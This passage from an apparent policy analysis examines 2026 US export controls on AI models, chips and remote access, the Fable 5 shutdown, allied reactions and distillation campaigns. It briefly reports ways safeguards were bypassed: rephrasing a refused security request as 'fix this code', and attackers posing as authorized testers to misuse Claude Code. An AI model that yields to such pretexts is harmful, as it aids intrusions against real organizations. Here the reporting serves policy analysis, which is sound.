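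A computing threshold is easier to apply than the ENFORCE Act's definition, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts and BIS can check the estimate against records. But the number of operations doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more dangerous models. The ENFORCE Act's definition is based on what a model can do, but somebody has to test for those abilities and decide how much help with a weapon is "substantial".

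The weights control also let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate what some rentals produced, though not the rentals themselves. The bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies to be careful when helping to train a model above the threshold for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in certain places. Suppose the Shenzhen company's California subsidiary rents chips in Virginia, trains a large model and sends the weights to China. The rental involves no export of chips, but sending the weights would be an export that needed a license.

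The rule also extended American jurisdiction to some weights produced abroad. It did so through a foreign direct product rule, which BIS uses to control certain foreign-made items because American technology helped to make them.

None of this had any practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had instructed enforcement officials not to apply it.

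The entry stayed in the regulations anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in May 2026. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. When the department restricted Anthropic's models the next month, its regulations still contained a control on weights that it had told its officials not to enforce. BIS deleted the entry on November 19, 2026.

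BIS wrote the control using powers it already had, which weakens the claim that it could do nothing about models without new legislation. This doesn't prove that a court would have upheld the control, because no company ever had a reason to challenge it. The control also left out open-weight models, whose developers would have had the strongest argument that BIS was restricting information.

According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, with an exception for some companies headquartered in the United States. Because of the deletion, an American developer that sends the weights of its best model there faces no comparable listed control, even though the weights may be worth far more than the chips.

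### Four kinds of access under the two bills

The ENFORCE Act and the House's Remote Access Security Act share a purpose but overlap less than one might expect. The table compares what BIS could require under each, assuming the secretary has made the risk finding needed under the remote access bill. The ENFORCE column is based on the bill as introduced.

| What the foreign user gets | House remote access bill (H.R. 2683) | ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) |
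|---|---|---|
| Chips rented in Malaysia from a local operator | License for the operator, the customer or both | Generally nothing, unless an American helps and the work involves a covered system |
| Chips rented in Virginia from an American company | License for the company, the customer or both | License for the company, but only if the work involves a covered system |
| Answers to prompts sent from Shenzhen to a model in Virginia | Probably a license for the developer, the user or both | License for the developer's service, if the model is a covered system |
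| Weights that an American developer copies to Singapore | Nothing new for the copying, but later remote use of the copy could need a license | License for the developer, if the model is a covered system |

The remote access bill works in the Malaysian case because the chips stay under American jurisdiction abroad. The ENFORCE Act's license power applies to Americans, so it would not reach a Malaysian company that rents out chips. A general-purpose chip also probably wouldn't count as a covered AI system, because it has no dangerous ability until someone runs a model on it. The ENFORCE Act might apply if an American cloud company ran the data center through a foreign branch. If the company used a Malaysian subsidiary instead, BIS would have to look for an American person or company supporting the work.

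When the chips are in Virginia, the operator is American, so the ENFORCE Act can apply. But whether the operator needs a license depends on what the customer is training or running, and a company that rents out chips may not know that. The remote access bill avoids this problem because BIS could require a license based on the chip and the customer, whatever the customer was doing.

For the prompt from Shenzhen, the remote access bill covers more models, while the ENFORCE Act has the firmer legal basis. The secretary could apply the remote access bill to a model that met none of the ENFORCE Act's tests if using the model "could pose a serious risk". But the text Lawler offered in June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee, extends section 1754(b)'s limit to remote access and leaves IEEPA's exemption unchanged. An AI company could argue that a text reply sent to Shenzhen is information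 and therefore exempt. The ENFORCE Act narrows the exemption. Its power over services may also fall outside section 1754(b), which limits controls on exports and transfers of items but doesn't mention services.

The ENFORCE Act applies most clearly to model weights. A developer might well copy a model to its own servers in Singapore to give customers in Asia faster replies, and BIS could require a license first. The remote access bill would not affect the copying, because that is an ordinary file transfer, but it could apply later if an engineer in Shenzhen used the Singapore copy over a network. Neither bill would do much about a foreign hacker who stole the weights. The ENFORCE Act's new license requirement would not cover the hacker, who would not seek a license anyway.

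BIS could mostly cover all four cases without the ENFORCE Act. It could use the remote access bill for rented chips and prompts, and put closed weights back on the control list under its existing powers. The ENFORCE Act would mainly add a stronger basis for controlling open-weight models and power over Americans who help foreign civilian laboratories build dangerous models. McCaul, however, said the act would not affect open-weight models.

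## The view that access controls cost more than they deliver

The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, accepts that both bills would probably limit what foreign adversaries can do with American AI, but objects that they would also restrict many uses that pose no threat. For example, airports and shops use face recognition for security, and armies use it for surveillance, so the ENFORCE Act's broad definition might cover the commercial product too. The forum also expects licensing to slow research, because an application may have to pass through several departments.

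Critics can point to a real case from June 2026. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it complied with the Commerce Department's order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by switching both models off for everyone for nearly three weeks. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, added that any later administration could use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient, without having to show harm.

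The order was an extreme control, imposed without notice on the citizens of every country. Neither bill requires anything like it, though both are broad enough to permit it. Critics say such controls drive customers to Chinese models, discourage allies from relying on American services, take tools from defenders as well as attackers, and force everyone to prove who they are. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

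### Customers who switch to Chinese models

A customer who loses access to an American model can download an open-weight one, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Within days of the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day. The company said that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

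Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send prompts to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) found that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% in the last week of June, while Z.ai's rose from nothing to 6.7%. It concluded that Z.ai had taken Anthropic's customers.

The same figures support a weaker conclusion. Anthropic had 19.1% of the traffic the week before it launched Fable 5, so about half of the later fall reversed the gain from the launch. The combined share of the five Chinese developers in the data also fell, from 67.6% to 65.8%, because DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost share while Z.ai gained it. Much of the apparent shift away from American models may have been competition among Chinese companies. A cheap and capable new model would probably have won customers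 that month anyway.

Supporters of controls can also reply that price drives the shift. AI companies charge for text by the token, and according to Gordon, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which used a different count of OpenRouter traffic, found that Chinese models had held more than 30% every week since early February, four months before the order, up from an average of 11% the year before. American companies have switched as well, though no export control is meant to cut them off. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* put the Chinese share of their use at about 60% by July.

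Price explains most of the trend, but reliability matters to customers too. The Information reported that developers who had built products on Fable 5 and then lost access to it were turning to open models, partly because the government would have difficulty taking those away. The order probably sped up an existing shift, but by an unknown amount. The effect is especially hard to judge because OpenRouter's users can change models more easily than a bank with a long contract can.

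A narrower control would drive away fewer customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, so a license requirement that applied only to Chinese users would take away little of their acknowledged business. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was criticizing chip sales as much as the ban when he called it "a gift to China" to ban Fable while selling China the chips to develop its own version, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

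The claim is also weaker for rented chips, because a company that loses its rental in Malaysia can't download a replacement. It would need other hardware, perhaps from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the Trump administration relaxed limits on chip sales to China in 2025 because it reasoned that tighter limits would hand the market to Huawei.

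### What allies said and did

Several allies had only just started using Mythos. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for letting selected organizations find flaws in their own software. Canada's government had gained access earlier that month. NATO lost access without notice, and the British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

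*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. A European Commission spokesman told Euronews (2026) that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* described the cut-off as the "kill switch" made real. Two executives who sell alternatives to American models also responded. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the cut-off a "massive wake-up call", and Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage, urged his country to become as self-reliant as it could.

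Governments then responded more cautiously, and much of what they did aimed at regaining access to American models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron led talks at the G7 summit on giving "trusted partners" access. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe, according to Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (2026). Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, which is also American. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners writes that the EU's senior digital official asked Washington for guaranteed access to chips and models but received nothing.

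There are some signs of a shift away from the United States. By October the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership, partly to explore alternatives to American AI. The European Commission has also proposed measures that would triple Europe's data center capacity in five to seven years. But it published them on June 3, before the order, and DigiconAsia expected negotiations to last 18 to 24 months. According to Nolan, the Commission had not settled how to finance the €422 billion of investment it wanted, and only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would be subject to a strong European sovereignty standard.

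France's decision to replace the American data company Palantir at its domestic intelligence agency shows how hard it is to stop relying on American AI. The prime minister announced the decision within days of the order, according to *Sovereignty fears to dog AI enthusiasm at France's Vivatech* (2026), though such a change normally takes much longer to arrange. Marchandon found in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* that the replacement, the French company ChapsVision, uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside French and Chinese ones.

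Marchandon's interviews with large European companies suggest that they care more about having several suppliers than about having European ones. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen along with American and European models, and one of its executives said self-sufficiency was "absolutely not the way to do it". The telecom company Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, since the model sends no data back. But these companies were already mixing suppliers before June.

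The best defense of Washington comes from a European critic of the order, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble. He argues that officials wanted the models offline for everyone and used export law because it was the quickest tool. Export law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, so the order did too. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis points out that Americans also lost the models, which makes it unlikely that the order was meant to single out Europe.

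This is a good answer to the charge that Washington was threatening its allies. It does much less to address their dependence on American services, as Christakis accepts, because a hospital that loses a service overnight is harmed just as much if nobody intended it. Still, the evidence so far doesn't show that allies stop relying on American services. They have started paying for backups and asking for guarantees, but the United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites, and few allies want to depend on China instead.

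### Defenders who lose their tools

Defenders of computer systems use the same skills as attackers to find flaws in software, but then fix what they find. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read a copy Anthropic sent her of the research that had alarmed the government. The researchers gave the models code containing known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts for testing the repairs. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues that this is ordinary defensive work and that no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at defense.

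Dozens of security professionals signed *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asking the Commerce Department to lift the order. They wrote that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could reproduce the results. Cody (2026) notes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that Project Glasswing had already identified more than 10,000 serious flaws in critical software. According to Politis, even the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos, which it had been testing.

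The letter's two main points are in tension. If other models can do the same work, defenders could have switched to them, and the order did them little harm. If Fable and Mythos were much better, the order harmed defenders considerably but also denied attackers something valuable. The tension is partly resolved because switching is harder for defenders. A hospital's security team may need approval to use another model, especially a Chinese one, and a criminal does not. SC Media quoted a critic who made a similar point. The order therefore plausibly harmed defenders, but nobody has measured how much.

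Supporters of access controls can point out that attackers use American models. Cody describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group the company linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got past the safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorized tests. Losing Claude Code would presumably have slowed them, at least until they found another tool.

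Cody concludes that no export rule could have stopped this, because an attacker's prompts look the same as a defender's. But that is also a reason to check who is sending them. Licenses could go to vetted hospitals and security companies in allied countries, much as Project Glasswing had already chosen its members. The June order instead shut out a French defender of critical infrastructure but did not cover an American cybercriminal, as Christakis observes. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, criticized the order but said that limits on exporting the most advanced models may sometimes be warranted under clear and consistent rules, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

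So this claim is a strong argument against a sudden ban on all foreigners and a weaker one against a control that exempts defenders. But some of the harm can outlast the control. To get the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to stricter safeguards, and Fable 5 now passes some routine coding and debugging requests to a weaker model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris warns that other American developers will feel pressure to do the same.

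### Identity checks for everyone

Exempting trusted users means finding out who they are. R Street points out that opening an account with a hosted model usually requires an email address and a registration form that doesn't ask for nationality. Users can also hide their location with a virtual private network, which routes the connection through another country. R Street therefore argues that nobody could enforce the June order selectively. Such an order also threatens privacy, because identifying users would mean collecting personal information that sign-up usually doesn't require.

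A provider that has to exclude foreigners must ask Americans to prove that they are not foreign. Location isn't enough proof, since an Indian engineer in California may be a foreign person under export law and an American on holiday in Paris is not. The provider would need passports or residence papers from a very large number of people, most of whom are of no interest to BIS. People also ask chatbots about their health, debts and employers, and linking those questions to passports would create records that thieves or governments might want.

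Supporters can reply that checks need only apply to large customers. That largely works for rented chips. A customer renting 2,000 chips is almost always a company that has to sign a contract and pay a large bill, so asking who owns it intrudes little on anyone's privacy. The approach works badly for hosted models, where a small account can be as worrying as a large one. Limiting the control to Chinese users wouldn't remove the problem, because a provider would have to check everyone to identify them reliably. The harm to privacy is still a prediction, however. In June Anthropic switched the models off without trying to establish its users' nationality.

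Universities also worry about licensing. They already need licenses to share some controlled technology with foreign students, and the American Action Forum expects both bills to add licenses for chips, models and cloud services. It cites figures showing that 83% of the doctorates international students earned in the United States in 2021 were in science and engineering. Under the House's remote access bill, a Chinese student in Boston who logs in to a cluster in Virginia could need a license. The Senate version would not apply, because it covers only users outside the country. Congress could meet most of the universities' objection to licenses for rented chips by choosing the Senate's wording.

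### Encryption and intrusion software

Critics often say that Washington has made this mistake before. Strong encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and in the 1990s the government classed it as a munition. Americans could use it freely at home but needed a license to export it. Federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann, a programmer whose email encryption software had spread abroad. Moussouris writes that the export rules led browsers and web services to ship with weak encryption, which attackers exploited. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's ordinary controls. Cody attributes the change to officials realizing that they could not contain published mathematics.

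The other precedent is from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", meaning tools for getting into other people's computers. The wording was so broad that it also covered researchers who report flaws and teams that respond to attacks. When the Commerce Department proposed an American rule to implement the controls, companies and security researchers protested until the department withdrew it. Moussouris served on the American expert group that won exemptions for defensive work after years of renegotiating the international text.

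R Street concludes that "export controls can only function where physical chokepoints exist." Cody similarly argues that a trained model is a file that anyone can send across the world in seconds. That is true of model weights. The comparison with encryption is very close for open-weight models because, like Zimmermann's program, they cannot be recalled once copied.

But Fable's users never had a copy of the model. Anthropic received the letter on a Friday evening and had disabled both models worldwide by midnight, which nobody could have done to published encryption software. Anthropic could easily cut off its users but had no good way to tell them apart. A leading model is also much harder for foreign competitors to replace than encryption was. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from published research, but training a leading model takes a great many chips and a lot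 of money. Distillation makes replacing a model easier, so the difference is one of time and cost, and it may shrink.

The Wassenaar case is a better precedent for hosted models, because its main problem was a definition that could not separate attack from defense, and keeping a model on its owner's servers does not solve that. The members of the arrangement kept the controls and narrowed them, so the case supports careful drafting and consultation, both of which an is-informed letter skips, more than it supports abandoning controls.

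Neither precedent is a strong argument against controls on rented chips. A chip in Malaysia is a physical object in a known building, so it meets R Street's own test. Cody even accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China's progress in advanced computing.

### The value of being depended on

Another argument is that using access controls often would weaken American influence. When ministries and banks abroad build their work on American models, Washington could threaten to withdraw access, but each actual withdrawal encourages users to prepare for the next one. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that acting alone might increase American leverage in the short term while encouraging allies to depend less on American AI later. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, wrote that Washington had shown that AI access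 is a tool of foreign policy, and that allies would remember this.

Even one use of the controls can weaken later threats. Suppose a bank would lose $10 million if its model were unavailable for three weeks, and a backup that prevented the whole loss would cost $500,000 a year. The backup is worth buying if the bank thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 5% a year. Before June 2026, many banks would have put that chance near zero. A bank that has since bought the backup may well keep it after the government lifts the order, and the next threat will then worry it less.

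Supporters of controls could answer that a power Washington never uses gives it no influence either. That is a fair point about rivals, but it doesn't explain why Washington should keep allies uncertain. Reiners proposes guaranteeing allies access to American AI. This would give up some leverage over them to keep them as customers, and Washington could still maintain strict controls on China.

The argument that access gives Washington influence is a weak reason to preserve Chinese access to hosted models, since the leading American companies don't officially offer them in China. It is a stronger reason to allow chip rentals, because the Shenzhen company that rents in Malaysia depends on hardware that Washington can influence. Cutting the company off would give it more reason to buy from Huawei. But Washington has this leverage only while the company still needs the chips.

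## The view that providers should screen and report their users, and whether they can

A government could also leave access open to most foreigners, require the companies that provide it to identify their customers, and punish the few who abuse it. A French bank would fill in a form and keep its access, while the Shenzhen company would lose its account. Supporters of this middle position want providers to do the screening because providers deal with users directly and BIS does not.

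Many of them also want other controls. Representative Moolenaar, who cosponsored the Remote Access Security Act, said in April 2026 that government and the private sector "must work together to stop China's attacks" on American models (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) called for companies and policymakers to act together, and argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because a company needs chips to train on the answers it collects.

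Screening works only if a provider can tell a Shenzhen company from a French bank, which is much easier for some kinds of access than for others.

### Identity checks at cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies check their foreign customers much as banks check theirs. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect a customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

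The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for requiring reports of AI training. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump had signed the day before leaving office in 2021. The department could therefore have gone ahead with the checks alone, but a year later it still hadn't done so.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, then drafted a bill that would have ordered the department to act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would have required American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. They would also have had to pass the results to the intelligence agencies if a customer had ties to certain foreign entities, a category the draft borrowed from tax law. Because the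 draft mentioned only foreign customers, the check could have missed the Shenzhen company's California subsidiary, which is legally American, unless the department's rules made providers look at who owned it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, which Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, has no such requirement. It would amend the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law that limits what providers may disclose about their customers. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by customers associated with adversaries of the United States.

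Some of the publicity seems to describe the January draft rather than the introduced bill. In the same press release, Moolenaar says the bill "will require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also describes identity checks as a requirement, in words that closely match the draft's title. The introduced bill's official title refers only to "exceptions for notifications" to the government.

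The bill would remove a real legal obstacle. Under the 1986 law, a provider can generally give customer records, though not the content of messages, to another company, but it generally can't give those records to a government agency. One of the law's exceptions lets a provider protect its own rights or property, and an AI developer that catches someone copying its model can probably rely on it. A cloud company loses no property when a customer pays its bills and trains a military model on rented chips, so it has more to gain from the new exception.

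But a provider that never checks who its customers are will have little to report, and the bill doesn't require it to check. A provider may also lose a valuable customer by reporting it. Some large cloud companies would probably report anyway to protect their reputations and government contracts. A small company that makes most of its money from one foreign customer has much less reason to report it.

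The 2024 proposal and Gottheimer's draft applied to American cloud companies, and the proposal also covered foreign resellers of their services. Neither covered foreign companies that run their own machines, such as Indosat, the Indonesian company that supplied INF Tech with Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The practical way for BIS to make such an operator screen its tenants is to attach conditions to the chips it buys, as the January 2026 rule did for some sales.

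### Reported distillation campaigns

AI developers already screen users, though no law requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude China through their terms of use. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from excluded countries. The Shenzhen company therefore isn't allowed to get an account through a subsidiary in Singapore.

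A developer can ban a customer quickly because it can close an account on suspicion, without a license requirement or an official finding. But the customer can try to open another account, and developers' disclosures suggest that this has happened on a large scale.

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models but did not say how many. OpenAI repeated the accusation to House lawmakers in February 2026, describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities" of American companies, according to a CNN report quoted by Dear Hueman.

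Later that month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude's capabilities* attributes just over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot, which leaves roughly 13 million for MiniMax.

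The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. In some prompts, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria. A developer can use such grades to train its own model, so each one may be worth more than an ordinary reply. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions.

In June 2026 Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had conducted about 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Ingham's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI* (2026). In September Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and described an Alibaba operation of 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If both figures describe the same operation,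 either it grew about fivefold over the summer or Anthropic had at first detected only about a fifth of it.

The American government has made similar accusations. In July a senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic had released Fable 5 six weeks earlier and had switched it off for nearly three of those weeks, so if the accusation is right, Moonshot collected what it needed very quickly.

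On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the public figures don't measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried, but it is weak evidence of how much its model improved.

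*Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs that accounts shared infrastructure. Anthropic also found DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and coordinated their requests. It said the metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

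A single account might not have looked unusual. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account and the June figures about 1,160. A programmer who uses Claude all day could easily send as many within weeks. Usage varied a lot between accounts, but the averages suggest that a limit on prompts per account would have inconvenienced many honest customers and only led the campaigns' operators to use more accounts.

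None of the companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. DeepSeek had earlier addressed OpenAI's charge in material published with a *Nature* paper in September 2025. It said the web pages it used for training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not set out to distill them. That may be true of the model in the paper, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later evidence about accounts.

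Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's accusations because it holds the logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' advisory supports the accusations, though less strongly if the agencies relied on the developers' own data. People also disagree about how wrong distillation is. Anthropic calls it a legitimate technique when developers use it on their own models, and Fortune (2026) placed the February accusations in a long debate over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. American developers have trained their own models on a great deal of other people's writing without asking. Still, opening thousands of accounts under false identities is deceptive regardless of who owns a chatbot's answers.

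### The bill to punish model extraction

A developer can close accounts, but that does little harm to a large company. In April 2026 Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which would add government penalties.

Under the bill, the State Department and other agencies would have 180 days to identify foreigners who carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. They would also identify foreign businesses that knowingly supplied accounts to get around developers' location bans. Developers could confidentially report attacks to the Commerce Department but wouldn't have to. The State Department would publish a list of recent attackers. BIS and its partner agencies would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, the blacklist of foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods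 and technology. The president could also freeze offenders' American assets.

The bill defines an attack as extracting a model's capabilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model. The user must also have evaded the developer's access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms of use that specifically forbid such training. The government could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries, coordination between accounts, or how well the queries fit another model's development schedule.

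Under this definition, a developer could turn a use of its model into a ground for sanctions by forbidding it in the terms of service. The bill also treats a foreigner from any country who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern". A graduate student in Toronto who trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would technically qualify, although an American student who did the same would not. The government would be very unlikely to sanction the Canadian, but the bill leaves that to its discretion. The bill as introduced also doesn't set out a way to contest a place on the public list.

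The bill is oddly lenient in requiring a vote on blacklisting only for attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete. The companies Anthropic accused in February could appear in that assessment and face sanctions for past attacks, but no one would have to consider blacklisting them unless they attacked again.

The penalties would hurt some companies much more than others. Alibaba has a lot to lose because it sells goods and cloud services around the world and has shares listed in New York. A young Chinese developer that has few foreign assets and already can't buy the best American chips might reasonably decide that a better model is worth being put on a list. The bill would also give governments and companies abroad a reason to avoid the developers it names, though that might matter little to users who download an open-weight model for free.

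The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying it out would take the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. The office expected the penalties to affect "very few additional people and entities". The bill would therefore cost far less than a licensing system for all foreign users. A few penalties could still deter others if they fell on the right companies.

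In June Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, identify attackers and publish the list. Commerce would also receive the developers' reports, so one department would collect much of the evidence and make the accusations.

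A bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on resisting distillation (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*), instead of imposing penalties. The guidance would probably help smaller developers most, since Anthropic already has a team looking for distillation campaigns.

### What a provider can see

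Suppose the Shenzhen company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, which tries to rent 2,000 chips from a cloud company and open accounts with an American model developer. Each provider has four main clues to who is behind the subsidiary.

The first is payment. For a large rental, the cloud company sends an invoice and receives a transfer from a named business, whose bank has done its own checks. The developer may have only a card number, or nothing for a free account. Some of the accounts in Anthropic's September disclosure used stolen cards, according to ClawBeat. Even an honest payment shows who paid but not where the money came from. If the customer goes through a reseller, the provider sees only the reseller's payment. Payment details are often more useful for linking several accounts to each other.

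Location is easy to check because every connection comes from an internet address that usually indicates a country. But users can disguise their location, as critics of the June order pointed out, and even an accurate location can be misleading, since the subsidiary's staff really are in Singapore. The cloud company can learn especially little from the login address, because one engineer anywhere can start a job that runs for months.

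Company ownership is the most relevant clue, because both Anthropic's ban and BIS's rules on chips depend on it. It is slow to establish, because the provider has to ask for documents and compare them with company registers, and some countries don't publish who owns a company. The provider must then decide how to count indirect ownership. Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the customer. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36%, less than half, yet the Shenzhen company controls the customer through the holding company. BIS's test is based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which avoids the arithmetic, but the provider still has to find the parent.

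The cloud company can afford a lawyer to work through this for a rental worth millions. The developer can do the same for its biggest corporate customers but not for everyone who pays $20 a month. A personal account has no corporate owner to look up, and if an engineer signs up under their own name, the provider may never learn who employs them.

Patterns of use are the fourth clue, and the two providers see different things. The cloud company sees how busy the chips are and how much data moves in and out. Thousands of chips working together at a steady rate for weeks are probably training a model, whereas demand from people using a finished model tends to rise and fall during the day. But the cloud company usually can't tell whether a model is being trained for translation or military planning, for example, without looking inside the customer's files, which contracts and encryption often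 prevent.

The developer can read the prompts, but honest use can look like distillation. Researchers who test a model send it thousands of structured questions, and a business may send millions of near-identical requests to sort its customers' complaints. The developer has to infer what people will do with the answers after they leave its servers.

Prompts can also come from someone other than the account holder. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic said that Chinese developers had forwarded their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Some prompts contained sensitive military and government data. Because real users wrote the prompts, they would have looked more natural than prompts written for distillation. Anthropic could not have learned anything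 about those users by checking the account holder's identity.

A provider can learn more by combining clues than from any one of them. Customers that use a lot of computing power are common, and so are Singapore companies with unclear owners, but one that also shares a payment method with 50 other accounts deserves a closer look. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company shared intelligence about malicious use with the authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Such sharing helps when different companies hold different clues.

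### Why large rentals are easier to screen

Even a good check produces many false alarms when very few users are barred. Suppose a model developer has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of them (0.1%) held by barred users. Its check catches 90% of the barred users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred users | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
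| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 | 989,110 |

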